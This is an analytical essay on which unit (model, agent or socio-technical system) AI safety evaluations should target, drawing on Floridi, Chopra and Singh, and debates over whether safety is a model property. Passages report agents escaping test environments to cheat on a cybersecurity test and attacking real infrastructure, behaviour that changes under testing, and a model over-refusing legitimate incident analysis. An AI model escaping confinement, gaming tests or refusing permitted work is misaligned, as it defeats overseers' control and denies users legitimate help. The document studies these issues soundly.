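# Choosing the unit of ethical evaluation for AI systems, and setting risk thresholds for unpredictability

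## What can be evaluated: a component, an agent or a whole system?

The unit of evaluation for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is what a safety or ethical verdict applies to. It may be a component, such as the trained model inside a chatbot; an agent, which is a model together with the software and permissions that let it act; or the whole system of machines, people, organisations and rules in which the agent works. Verdicts on different units can differ. A model can answer every test question correctly while the factory that uses it becomes more dangerous, and a mediocre model may do no harm in a workplace where people check its output.

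The choice of unit also affects limits on risk. A risk threshold is a stated level of risk above which developers must change a system or stop building or using it. Each threshold must specify which unit it applies to. For example, evidence that a developer has met a limit on how unpredictable a model's answers may be does not show that anyone has met a limit on how unpredictable a factory may become.

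### From component to socio-technical system

A component is a part with its own specification, such as a model, a sensor, a search tool or a filter that blocks certain outputs. The specification states what the part should output for a given input, so engineers can test it alone. In AI, the model gets the most attention of any component, but its boundary is not obvious. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It reports 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", and many of the "AI model" definitions rely on the word "system".

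Their own proposal for today's neural networks is that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture needed to compute with them. A system adds an interface for inputs and outputs and the configuration that connects the pieces. To decide whether a doubtful element belongs to the model, they ask whether the system needs it to draw inferences, whether training changes it, and whether it usually stays fixed after release. The trained parameters pass these tests. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before each conversation, does not pass, though it can change the answers a great deal. A database from which the software fetches documents for the model to read, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, does not pass either, so an outdated document in it is a fault of the system and not of the model.

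"Agent" has a handy formula in *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026): agent equals model plus harness, where the harness is all the code and configuration that is not the model. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) is stricter and requires four elements at once:

- a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation
- an interface to tools
- some management of the text the model has in view
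- control mechanisms that limit and check what happens

A script that sends one question to a model and prints the reply is not an agent. In an agent, the model proposes an action, and *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes the harness as determining whether the command runs and with which credentials. An agent that can delete a customer database is very different from one that can only read it, even if both use the same model.

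A socio-technical system is the technology together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives that shape what it does. A hospital ward, with its diagnostic software, nurses and staffing rules, is one example. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) traces the idea to 1950s studies of the social upheaval that followed the mechanisation of coal mining. In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) count people as part of an autonomous system. They also assert that the vast majority of system failures come from mistakes in the "outer loop", meaning the human team and organisation behind the design and deployment. They give no count, so this is better read as the judgement of a large group of researchers than as a measurement. Their example of a robot swarm is more convincing. Engineers can specify each robot in the ordinary way, but the swarm's performance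 depends on behaviour that arises only when the robots interact, which no single robot's specification covers.

The term "AI system" can mislead, because in official documents it usually means the technical product alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) treats agents as a subset of AI systems in this sense, the ones that pursue goals and can directly alter their surroundings. Under this definition, someone can evaluate an "AI system" without watching a person use it. Choosing a unit also differs from choosing a level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer uses to describe the thing under study.

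### A superseded procedure

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives a small example that involves all three units. A maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it and does the wrong thing. No component seems to have failed in isolation. The paper gives no further details, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the technician is replacing a hose on a hydraulic press. The old procedure was to switch off the pump and undo the fitting. The workshop has since added an accumulator, a vessel that keeps oil under pressure even when the pump is off, and the new procedure requires the technician to bleed it first.

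The harm is the injury when oil bursts from the fitting. Safety engineers often say "loss" or "accident" instead, and *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) includes property damage, pollution and failed missions as well as death and injury. A hazard comes earlier, and Thomas defines it as a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss if it coincides with the worst conditions in the environment. The hazard here is a pressurised hose that the technician believes to be empty, and whether anyone gets hurt depends on conditions such as where the technician's face is.

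Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, to mean any event or activity that could cause harm, so retrieving the old document would itself be a hazard. The narrower sense is more useful for design, since engineers have some control over the pressure in the hose but very little over where people stand. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to analysing hazards across whole systems, advise that a list of losses should not refer to individual components. The list here should therefore include "injury to a technician" but not "retrieval error", because listing the error would mean deciding which component was at fault before the analysis begins.

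Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, a definition that the entry *risk* in Electropedia (2013), an international vocabulary of electrical engineering, takes from a standards guide of 1999. For violations by an AI system Pan and colleagues write it as

R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

that is, the chance of a violation multiplied by the average severity of the violations that occur. If the assistant serves an outdated procedure in one job in 1,000, and such a job costs 5,000 euros on average in damage and injury, the risk is 5 euros per job. The figure is the same if 99 of every 100 such jobs cost nothing and the hundredth costs 500,000 euros. Pan and colleagues warn that agents tend towards this second pattern, with mostly benign failures and a few catastrophic ones, so the average alone can mislead.

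Reliability is the probability that a system does its intended job over a stated period under stated conditions. It differs from safety. An assistant that crashes every other morning is unreliable, but harmless if the technicians then fetch the current manual from the office. If the specification is to return the best-matching document in the database, an assistant can do that reliably and still send every technician to a pressurised hose. Reliability also differs from predictability, which is the degree to which someone can say in advance what a system will do. For example, a machine that breaks down every Monday is unreliable but quite predictable.

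### What three testers would report

A tester gives the model the procedure, asks how to change the hose, and compares the answer with the document. The model reproduces the steps accurately and passes. The search tool also passes its test, because the document it found concerns the right press and the right job. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. Both test results are correct, but they only verify the two parts. If a tester adds "and still in force" to the search tool's specification, the same tool fails on the same document. Whether a component failed therefore depends on what its specification requires, and the person who knows which procedure is in force works in the workshop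 rather than the test laboratory.

To evaluate the agent, a tester runs the complete assistant on realistic requests, against the real document store, and records each step. If the store held old and new versions of several procedures, the tester would report that the assistant took the top search result, never compared revision numbers, and called the document current without evidence. Repeated runs would show how often this happens. Pan and colleagues want such tests to cover the entire sequence of steps, including whether the agent used valid information, stayed within its permissions and declined to answer when it should have. The tester still does not know what a technician does with a wrong answer.

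To find that out, an evaluator has to go to the workshop. They might give technicians the assistant and a mock press with no oil in it, watch them work, and trace each document back to whoever maintains it. The evaluator might find that technicians rarely question the screen (automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated systems without checking them enough), that nobody is responsible for withdrawing old procedures, and that the foreman counts finished hoses per shift. Or the evaluator might find that everyone in this workshop habitually reads the pressure gauge before touching a fitting, so the wrong answer injures no one. In that case the model passes, the agent fails and the workshop passes, but the workshop's pass depends on a habit that the next recruit may not have.

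### Four levels of failure

Pan and colleagues sort failures more finely, into four levels. The workshop cases in the table are illustrations and not theirs.

| Level | What goes wrong | A case in the workshop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Technical component | Wrong predictions, unsupported statements, changed data, faults in retrieval or infrastructure | The search tool returns the procedure for another press |
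| 2. Operational loop | Wrong tool, stale memory, skipped checks, endless retries, late calls for help | The assistant never compares revision numbers |
| 3. Agentic conduct | Breaches of authorisation, honesty, privacy, safety, reversibility or oversight | The assistant signs off an inspection that only a supervisor may sign |
| 4. Network and governance | Cascading errors, details lost between agents, misaligned incentives, agents that fail together | A second assistant "confirms" the answer from the same outdated database |

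Level 1 matches the component. The scheme adds most by dividing the agent between Levels 2 and 3. Level 2 covers whether the agent's loop ran its checks and obeyed its stopping rules, and Level 3 covers whether the resulting actions stayed within what someone had authorised. An agent can run every check and still exceed its authority if no check covers the relevant limit, or skip every check and stay within it by luck. Pan and colleagues prescribe validators, rollback and escalation rules for the loop. For conduct, they prescribe minimal permissions, kill switches, and gates that the agent cannot waive. Their rule of thumb is to specify the agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and to restrict its authority as if it were an untrusted account.

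Level 3 concerns an agent's observable actions and their effects, so words like "conduct" and "honesty" do not imply a judgment of the agent as a person. Pan and colleagues argue that engineers should not treat the agent as a moral subject, or as the control accountable for the outcome. Whether an AI has moral status, meaning that its own interests count and someone could wrong it, is a separate question. People who disagree about whether the assistant is a mere tool or deserves protection can still agree that it had no authority to sign off the inspection.

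Level 4 matches the socio-technical system less closely, since it deals mostly with networks of agents and their governance. Pan and colleagues don't assign the trusting technician to any level, because they treat automation bias and unclear lines of escalation as conditions that influence whether people catch a technical failure. An evaluator of the workshop would study training and workload directly.

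The levels are also perspectives on an incident, and several can apply to the same one. In cybersecurity tests that several organisations reported in 2026, with ordinary safeguards reduced or switched off, agents got out of their test environments and affected real systems. Pan and colleagues identify all four levels in these incidents. The agent discovered a route out, kept acting past the intended boundary, produced unauthorised effects, and exposed weak oversight of the test environment. Some of their other classifications are open to dispute. They class a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, apparently AI-generated, as primarily a Level 1 failure. But the firm delivered the report under its own name, so an evaluator who started from Level 4 would want to know how it got past review.

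### Why the choice matters in practice

The unit of evaluation determines what evaluators test. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) summarises a three-layer framework that Weidinger and colleagues proposed in 2023. The layers cover technical parts in isolation, people interacting with the system, and effects on institutions, the economy and the environment. Tests in the first layer give early signs of harm but are not enough to establish it. The framework has no separate layer for the agent, so an evaluator who follows it closely could miss the skipped revision check.

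The choice of unit also affects who must act on the result, sometimes through a court ruling. Sun and colleagues discuss a Chinese case in which the developers of an application called AlienChat were found guilty of producing obscene material. The court blamed the system's developer rather than the underlying model because components around the model had elicited the output. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data behind its model, then let it return after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. That remedy changed the system, but the data may have remained embedded in the model. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, argued that its algorithm was a neutral component separate from its database of faces. It continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the European Union, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues concede that differences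 in privacy law mainly explain that split, so the case is weaker evidence than the other two that the choice of unit matters.

Evaluations can also miss harms that they don't look for. *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out that a model can do well on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) while the harness around it grants credentials too broadly. A test of the model alone cannot detect this. Advice that is safe for one person may also be unsafe for another, and *Safe for Whom?* (2025) measures the gap between safety scores that ignore who is asking and scores for specific user profiles. *The Missing Variable* (2025) finds that current methods for rating risk, including those for AI, have no explicit term for socio-technical attributes. In the workshop example, such a method could register a faulty search tool but not the foreman's count of hoses.

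*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws the most radical conclusion, that only a whole system can be safe and that claims about safe components mean little without a context of use. The hose example supports half of this. The model's test could not have shown that it was safe for the workshop, but it did show that the model had copied the steps faithfully, so whoever repairs the assistant can start with the document store.

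## Does the choice of unit change the moral verdict?

In the workshop example, the model passed, the assistant failed and the workshop passed. These verdicts conflict only if they answer the same question. In 2004 the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders proposed a way to state which question a verdict answers, and used it to define when a machine, an animal or an organisation acts well or badly.

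### Observables and levels

*Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) defines a level of abstraction as any finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a typed variable, meaning a name and the set of values it can take, together with a statement of which feature of the thing under study it represents. If one researcher uses h for a person's height in feet and another uses it for height in metres, they share a variable but have different observables. For wine, a taster's level of abstraction includes acidity and colour, while a buyer's includes price and vintage.

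The analyst then states which combinations of values can occur. For example, each of the four traffic lights at a crossroads can be green, but if they work properly they can't all be green at once. The analyst may also collect several levels and specify how their observables relate, so that the descriptions are consistent. Floridi and Sanders call such a collection a gradient of abstractions. Floridi later calls it an interface, though in their article on morality that word means the observables at a single level.

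Their chess example shows how a level that leaves out half the observables can make a game with strict rules look random. To an observer who sees only which column each piece is in, a bishop looks like a rook moving sideways, a rook moving along its column seems to stand still, and captures seem to happen at random. A second observer who sees only the rows has an equally poor view, but the two can reconstruct the whole game by combining their notes.

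An evaluator can judge the same unit at several levels. For example, they can judge an assistant by the accuracy of its answers or by the injuries that follow from them. But the choice of unit limits what the evaluator can observe, and this is the main way it changes the verdict. A tester who has only the model cannot record the pressure in a hose.

### When something counts as an agent

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders use "agent" more broadly than AI engineers do, to include animals and organisations. They require an agent to have three properties, each relative to a level of abstraction. It must be interactive, meaning it responds to a stimulus by changing state; autonomous, meaning it can change state without a stimulus; and adaptive, meaning it can change the rules by which its state changes.

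*Artificial agents and their moral nature* (Floridi, 2014) illustrates this with Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie built from matchboxes and beads. Each of about 300 boxes represents a position, and the coloured beads inside represent the possible moves. The operator selects a move by drawing a bead at random. After a lost game, the operator removes one bead for each move Menace made. After a draw the operator doubles those beads, and after a win quadruples them. With enough games, Menace stops losing.

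| What the observer sees | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptive | An agent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A single game | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A series of games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A series of games, the beads and the written rules | Yes | Yes | No | No |

In the last row, the rule that seemed to change is a fixed rule applied to a changing number of beads. The same is true of a chatbot that saves notes about its user. The user sees its behaviour change, while an engineer who can read the notes sees the same trained parameters applied to a longer text. For commercial software, Floridi favours the level that conceals the code, because users have no access to it. Oddly, this means a company could turn an agent into a non-agent by publishing its code, without altering anything the software does.

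### Morality as a threshold

In his chapter, Floridi counts an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. To judge such an agent, the evaluator defines a threshold function, which takes the values of all the observables at a level of abstraction and returns one value. People agree in advance on a tolerance for that value. In the 2004 article, an agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. For software, the function can be a formula, but the tolerance still comes from human ethical judgement. For a futuristic hospital thermostat that monitors patients, Floridi suggests using the distance between their actual and desired well-being as the threshold function.

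In this example with invented figures, a hospital's AI assistant recommends doses of paracetamol, a painkiller that damages the liver in overdose. The hospital allows at most 1 gram per dose and 4 grams in any 24 hours. Let d be the recommended dose and t the amount the patient has received in the past 24 hours, both in grams.

- At the level of the single dose, the only observable is d. The threshold function is d and the tolerance is 1.
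- At the level of the patient's day, the observables are d and t. The threshold function is t + d and the tolerance is 4.

At 2 p.m. the assistant recommends 1 gram, and a nurse gives it. The patient has already had three doses of 1 gram and one of 0.5 grams, some of them in the emergency department, whose records the assistant cannot read. The recommendation passes under the first function, which returns 1, but fails under the second, which returns 3.5 + 1 = 4.5.

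The verdicts concern the same recommendation to the same patient at the same minute, but they don't contradict each other because the functions have different inputs. The statement "the recommendation was acceptable" is incomplete unless it specifies the level of evaluation.

### Is the choice of level arbitrary?

Floridi denies that anyone can get the verdict they want by choosing the right level, even if every verdict depends on a level. People can rank levels by how informative and coherent the resulting descriptions are and how consistent they are with the data, and they can compare two analyses fairly if both use the same level. The choice of level also depends on its purpose. In *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*, Floridi notes that three colours are enough to describe the state of a traffic light in Rome, but that someone who wants to build one needs a measure of wavelength.

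This defence does not need any level to be natural. Nothing about the matchboxes makes a series of games a more natural thing to observe than the beads. Floridi and Sanders concede that reality may not come divided into levels, and they defend levels only as ways of observing and interpreting a system. The level at which they identify moral agents is also a construction, with little beyond observables for interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. A critic can fairly call it too simple to capture what people mean by morality, but it could still be a good level for finding out which machines need supervision.

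In the hospital example, the right level depends on the purpose. The single dose is the right level for checking whether the dose calculator works, and the 24-hour total would only confuse that diagnosis. But the single dose is the wrong level for protecting the patient's liver, because adding one observable that matters to the liver reverses the verdict. In general, a level leaves out too much for a purpose if a further fact relevant to that purpose would change the verdict.

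Under this test, a vendor can still choose a convenient purpose. A company that sells dose calculators, for example, would rather answer the technician's question than the patient's. To prevent this, someone other than the vendor should state the purpose before anyone sees the results.

### Harm from acceptable actions

None of the five doses exceeded 1 gram, but together they were an overdose. In *Distributed Morality in an Information Society*, Floridi (2012) calls it "distributed morality" when actions that are neutral or negligible on their own add up to something good or evil. He compares this to distributed knowledge, as when one person knows only that either the car is in the garage or Jill has it, and another knows only that it is not in the garage. Together they know that Jill has the car, though neither knows it alone.

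His model has two further thresholds, one from neutral to good and one from neutral to evil. An action too weak to cross either remains neutral. This makes surroundings tolerant of small wrongs. His example is a speeding driver who harms nobody because the rest of the traffic absorbs the risk. It also makes them resistant to small kindnesses, which may change nothing unless many people act together.

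Most of Floridi's detailed examples are benign. The Co-operative Bank in Britain gave Oxfam 25 pence for every £100 that customers spent on a linked credit card, plus a payment for each new account, and the cards raised £3 million between 1994 and 2007. But each payment was a small good that the customer had chosen, so the total is a sum of small goods, and Floridi says he wants to set aside cases that reduce to individual actions with a moral value of their own. The overdose fits his idea better, because the first gram did no harm and would have stayed harmless if nobody had given the rest.

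Distributed morality gives a reason to evaluate a larger unit even when nobody has made a mistake. An evaluator who checked each dose against its own limit would find nothing wrong on the ward. Safety engineers have a related idea, the accident in which no component fails. Floridi recommends aggregating actions that could do good and fragmenting those that could do harm. He also recommends building what he calls infraethics, practices such as trust and transparency that make good conduct easier without being good in themselves. In the hospital, a shared drug record would help by letting whoever orders the fifth dose see the other four.

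### Can an agent act well in a bad system?

Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, go further and argue that whether an agent's actions are ethical depends on whether the socio-technical system around it is ethical. Their example is Jean Valjean, who steals bread in *Les Misérables* to feed his sister's family. If stealing is wrong and so is letting the family starve, he has no right option. Chopra and Singh fault the society that put him in that position and decline to judge him.

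They define a system as ethical at a given time, relative to a set of values, if its outcomes at that time align with those values. Rules matter as a means to those outcomes. In their imagined system of driverless cars, a manufacturer could listen to passengers' conversations to target advertisements. This would break no rule the participants had written, but it would conflict with the privacy they wanted to protect. Governance is the work of realigning rules, values and outcomes when they diverge.

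Chopra and Singh apply this to a lending algorithm, in a case adapted from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The algorithm uses no racial criterion, yet it rejects creditworthy Black applicants. In one version, a regulator investigates and finds that the lender broke no rule, did not foresee the result and was not negligent. An evaluation of the lender's conduct alone would end with that finding. The regulator also looks at the outcome, tightens the rules against discrimination, and may require lenders to monitor their results and report them quarterly.

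The lending case supports a modest version of their claim, that we can miss a wrong the whole system produces if we judge only the agent's conduct. The stronger version, that whether the system is ethical determines whether the agent is, is harder to accept. Suppose Valjean had taken the bread from a family hungrier than his own. French society would be just as much at fault, but the theft would be worse. Two agents in the same bad system can behave differently, and we would miss that difference if we judged only the system.

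The definition also doesn't settle which values a system should have or how closely it must align with them. Chopra and Singh accept that two systems can each be ethical by their own values and unethical by the other's, so a slaveholding society could count as ethical by its own values. An evaluator must still argue for the values. The evaluator also needs something like Floridi and Sanders's tolerance to distinguish a lending system that wrongly rejects one applicant in 100,000 from one that wrongly rejects one in three, since both depart from fair lending.

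### Objections to the threshold account

Many philosophers think that this account counts too many things as moral agents. Brey (2014) points out that the term "moral agent" has traditionally applied to beings who know right from wrong, choose freely and can bear responsibility. He proposes a "structural ethics" as an alternative to calling artefacts moral agents. Véliz (2021) asks whether moral agency can exist without sentience. She describes algorithms as a kind of functional moral zombie, by analogy with the imaginary zombies that are physical copies of people but have no experiences.

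Floridi answers with a thought experiment about two agents, H and W, that work in a hospital. Both respond to patients, make flexible decisions and revise their methods. H kills a patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is artificial, but an observer at the chosen level cannot tell which is which. He argues that both must therefore be moral agents. Goals would not distinguish them, because software can have goals too, and intentions cannot be observed directly.

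H and W look alike because the chosen level leaves out everything that might distinguish them, so the argument proves less than it seems to. In the chess example, a bishop and a rook also look alike to an observer who sees only columns, but they are still different pieces. The remaining point is about the definition of "moral agent". If the term means only an adaptive source of good or harm, then some software qualifies, but little follows about what it deserves or whether anyone should blame it. Safety evaluators don't need the label, since a dose calculator with fixed rules can exceed a dosage limit even though it fails the test of adaptability.

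Another worry is that the account obscures the designers' responsibility. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use the same method to compare the user's view of an agent with the designer's. They imagine a table that controls the agent's behaviour. If the agent cannot modify the table, the designer can see that it clearly differs from a human being, and they conclude that it is not a moral agent and that the designer is fully responsible for what it does. Even if the agent can rewrite the whole table, learn, and form something like intentions, they hold that the designer retains strong moral responsibility.

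Floridi's chapter suggests a reply to his critics. Teams write software, managers shape it, and much of it relies on bought-in parts of uncertain origin, so there may be no single designer. He also says that calling an artificial agent a moral agent does not cancel its creators' responsibilities. But he counts it as an advantage that people can stop looking for a responsible individual whenever something bad happens, which is what worries his critics. In the hospital, somebody decided that the assistant would not read the emergency department's records, and no one can see that decision from the nurse's screen. Grodzinsky and colleagues are right that an evaluator also needs the designer's view, though the method allows evaluators to take it.

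The third objection is about chance. If one violation makes an agent evil, then almost any system with a random element will become evil if it runs for long enough. Suppose an assistant breaks its threshold once in 10,000 actions on average, each time independently. The probability of at least one violation is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

after n actions. That is about 63 per cent after 10,000 actions and 99.995 per cent after 100,000. A far worse assistant, which violates the threshold once in 100 actions, has a 95 per cent chance of a clean record if people use it only five times. The rule would penalise heavy use more than bad design.

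In earlier work, Floridi and Sanders called an email filter's action bad if it misplaced any message. For a filter that keeps learning, Floridi suggests that a more realistic standard would allow a fixed percentage of errors.

This repair works, but it needs more detail than he gives. He requires the function to stay within the tolerance at all times, and a filter that misplaces its very first message has an error rate of 100 per cent at that moment. The evaluator has to specify a window, such as the last 1,000 messages. A percentage also treats a lost advertisement and a lost hospital appointment as equal, so the function should weight errors by the harm they do. And the verdict now applies to a run of conduct. It no longer says whether any particular action was wrong. (How large the tolerance should be is a separate problem.)

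### Who is responsible?

An evaluation can find that a ward gave too much paracetamol without settling who is to blame. Much of the confusion between causing harm and deserving blame comes from the word "accountable". Floridi's chapter uses it for any agent that is the source of something good or evil, and reserves "responsible" for agents with the right intentional states, who can deserve praise or blame. A search-and-rescue dog is accountable for saving a life but not responsible for it. Developers can modify, isolate or delete a harmful program without punishing it, much as people raise a river's banks to prevent a flood.

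For Chopra and Singh, by contrast, being accountable means that others may call on you to explain what happened. They imagine a nurse who gives a controlled drug without a prescription because the patient is dying. The nurse must account for breaking the rule, but may also be praised for breaking it. In the lending case, the company answers to the regulator even though it did nothing blameworthy. Neither a dog nor a lending algorithm can be accountable in this sense, because nobody can call them to a hearing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility and accountability sometimes overlap and that philosophers still dispute what sets moral responsibility apart, so anyone writing a rule should say which sense they mean.

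Responsibility is harder to allocate when harm is distributed, because there may be no culprit. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, proposes that every agent who helped cause the harm should by default be fully responsible for it, whatever they intended. An agent can avoid responsibility by showing that it was not involved, and responsibility can also vary with each agent's ability to prevent the harm. He borrows the idea partly from strict liability, the legal doctrine under which someone can be liable for damage without being at fault, and partly from the way engineers train neural networks, by passing an error back through the connections that produced it.

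Two Dutch Supreme Court cases show that the unit that breaks a rule can differ from the party held responsible. In both, a whole row broke a limit on how many could be side by side, but the court held individual members responsible. Dutch law lets two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the court held each of three cyclists entirely responsible, because any of them could easily have put things right. On the river Merwede, three boats could moor side by side, but not four. In 1931 the court held only the fourth boat responsible, because it would have been much harder for the other three to put things right.

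Floridi admits that his default can seem unfair. His main answer is that everyone should know the rule in advance, so that it prevents harm instead of punishing people for bad luck. He also admits that the rule may make people too cautious. Some cyclists might stop riding in pairs, and by the same logic a nurse might withhold a painkiller that a patient needs. The reasoning in the boat case fits the hospital better. The nurse who gave the first gram could not have prevented the fifth dose, but whoever kept the two sets of records apart could have done so by connecting them.

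## What does testing a model or component on its own establish?

The company that trained the model inside the hospital's dosing assistant has probably never seen the ward's drug records, but it can still test the model separately from the assistant. Gringras (2026) points out in *Safety Under Scaffolding* that most published safety results come from tests like this.

### Why test the part alone?

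A test of a model is much easier to repeat than a test of a product. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test for *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Researchers can submit questions in batches through the API, the channel by which other software sends text to a model. On the chat websites, the team limited itself to 150 queries every three hours. One pass through the 28,659 questions in its six general benchmarks would take nearly 24 days at that rate, so the team cut the set to 858. The websites' terms of service may also forbid automated queries, which could stop another team from repeating the work.

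But repeating a test only helps if the model stays the same. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested nominally the same OpenAI model through the API twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed.

Component tests also help locate faults. When a chat product starts to behave differently, a tester who tests one part while holding the others fixed can tell, unlike an outsider, whether the company changed the model, the standing instructions or something else. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* by Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), an assessment catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, lists remedies separately for the data, the AI component, the software around it and its operation.

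A fix to a shared part reaches every product that adopts the new version. If the maker retrains a model that confuses milligrams with micrograms, every hospital assistant built on it can improve. The maker can retrain the model without asking anyone, but it can't connect a ward's records to the assistant. Its control over the model also makes it an obvious party for legal duties.

### Published weights and harm before release

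Some developers publish a model's weights (its trained parameters). Anyone can then run the model without the developer's filters, system prompt or monitoring, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The developer therefore has to build any safeguards into the model before release.

This is a good argument for testing early, but it also limits what the test should measure. People who hold the weights can alter them, and *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) found that safeguards based only on refusal were the most fragile under such changes. A high refusal rate before release is therefore poor evidence of how altered copies will behave, so the tester needs to know what the model can do once its refusals are gone.

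The other argument is that an AI may cause harm before it is released as a product. Korzekwa (2023) argues in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that an advanced AI could do serious damage during development, for example by escaping its test environment or manipulating the people who work on it. Korzekwa is objecting to the assumption, common in proposals for regulating AI, that an AI is like a car with a faulty brake line, which doesn't threaten the public until it is on the road.

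This was a forecast in 2023, but in July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, detected an autonomous attack on its infrastructure. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal cybersecurity test. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, from the AI Safety Newsletter, reports that the models had escaped their confinement to try to cheat on the test. OpenAI had recently released one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was more powerful and not yet available to the public, so an evaluation of the finished product would have come too late.

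But the incident supports evaluating early more clearly than it supports evaluating the bare model. The models could attack a server only because they were acting through software that could reach one, so the relevant unit was an agent in a laboratory. Developers do not always say which unit they mean. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) that Google DeepMind wrote for internal deployment. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails.

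Korzekwa's essay also argues that a finished model may not keep behaving as it did under test, which is a reason not to rely on component tests. In one example, a researcher simulating evolution tested each mutant organism in a separate environment and eliminated any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there.

### Is safety a property of the model?

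In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by looking at a model alone. They are writing mainly about misuse. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Whether a use is harmful often depends on context, such as who is asking, why, and what they will add to the output.
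2. A model has only the context that someone gives it, and a malicious user will leave out the incriminating part.
3. Harmful and harmless requests can therefore reach the model in the same words.
4. A model that cannot tell them apart has to help with both or refuse both, and refusing both may cost too much.
5. The main defences against misuse must therefore be outside the model.

Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudulent email persuades someone to open a malicious link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which an email scanner can check but the model is never shown. If requests to write phishing emails really are indistinguishable from requests to write honest ones, any rule will refuse the same share of each, so a model that blocks 90 per cent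 of the phishing requests will also block 90 per cent of the matching honest ones.

The second step is the easiest to challenge, because an agent asked to run the whole fraud, including the false login page, has the context that the chatbot lacked. A careful fraudster could still split the work between separate conversations. The argument is strongest when users hide their purpose. It is weaker for a hospital or a bank, which has good reason to tell the model who its users are and what they may do.

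Wrongful refusals also cause harm. *The safety penalty*, a post by the security company Cisco Talos, reports that Hugging Face's usual cloud-based language model refused to help investigate the July attack. Without context, a request to analyse an attack can look much like a request to carry one out.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not conclude that testing or training models is useless. They accept that some outputs, such as child sexual abuse material, are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also think their argument is weaker for bias, accidents and other failures that don't involve misuse.

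They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, until a reader pointed out that the model cannot determine whether the person consented. They now treat these images as an example of their rule. They add, however, that refusing to generate any nudes is a worthwhile trade-off, which developers can try to enforce in the model, at least if its weights are private.

That concession is close to the view of the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe argues that some interventions make sense in the model and others in the system or its context of use. Finding the best place takes skill, in O'Keefe's view, and blanket statements that rule out either are unhelpful.

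The positions conflict less than the titles do. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what someone must know before calling a use safe, while O'Keefe asks where an intervention does the most good. Both can be right about intimate images, since the model lacks the context to judge whether a use is safe but is still a good place to intervene.

Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with O'Keefe about where defences against misuse should go by default. They would put most of them outside the model and treat the rest as exceptions, whereas O'Keefe would decide case by case. The better policy depends on how many serious misuses require only innocent-looking requests, and on how much honest users lose when a model refuses their requests.

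### Two contrasting requests

Suppose a user asks for a friendly email urging a named colleague to open a shared document before five o'clock. A tester can measure how persuasive the email is, but has no basis for calling the response safe or unsafe. If the model refuses, it has probably failed an honest office worker. If the email is part of a fraud, someone has to check the link or the account to find out. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a company reviewing an account may have hundreds of queries to go on, while the model has to judge each one as it arrives, and this is true of the email request.

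If the user asks for complete instructions for making a chemical weapon, the tester can score the response from the text alone, because almost no context would make it acceptable for a public chatbot to comply. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), in *The Illusion of Evaluation*, use a similar case to argue that a single verified failure may justify restricting access, even if nobody knows how often the model would fail. Refusing such requests does very little harm to honest users, and a fix in the model protects every product that uses it. O'Keefe is right about such cases, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own exceptions allow for them.

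Passing this test shows that the model refuses the direct request, but not that it is no help in making the weapon. A determined person could ask a long series of ordinary chemistry questions instead. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of the questions useful for making a biological weapon would concern synthetic biology in general, and that a model could therefore be sure of not helping only if it refused to assist with any bioengineering.

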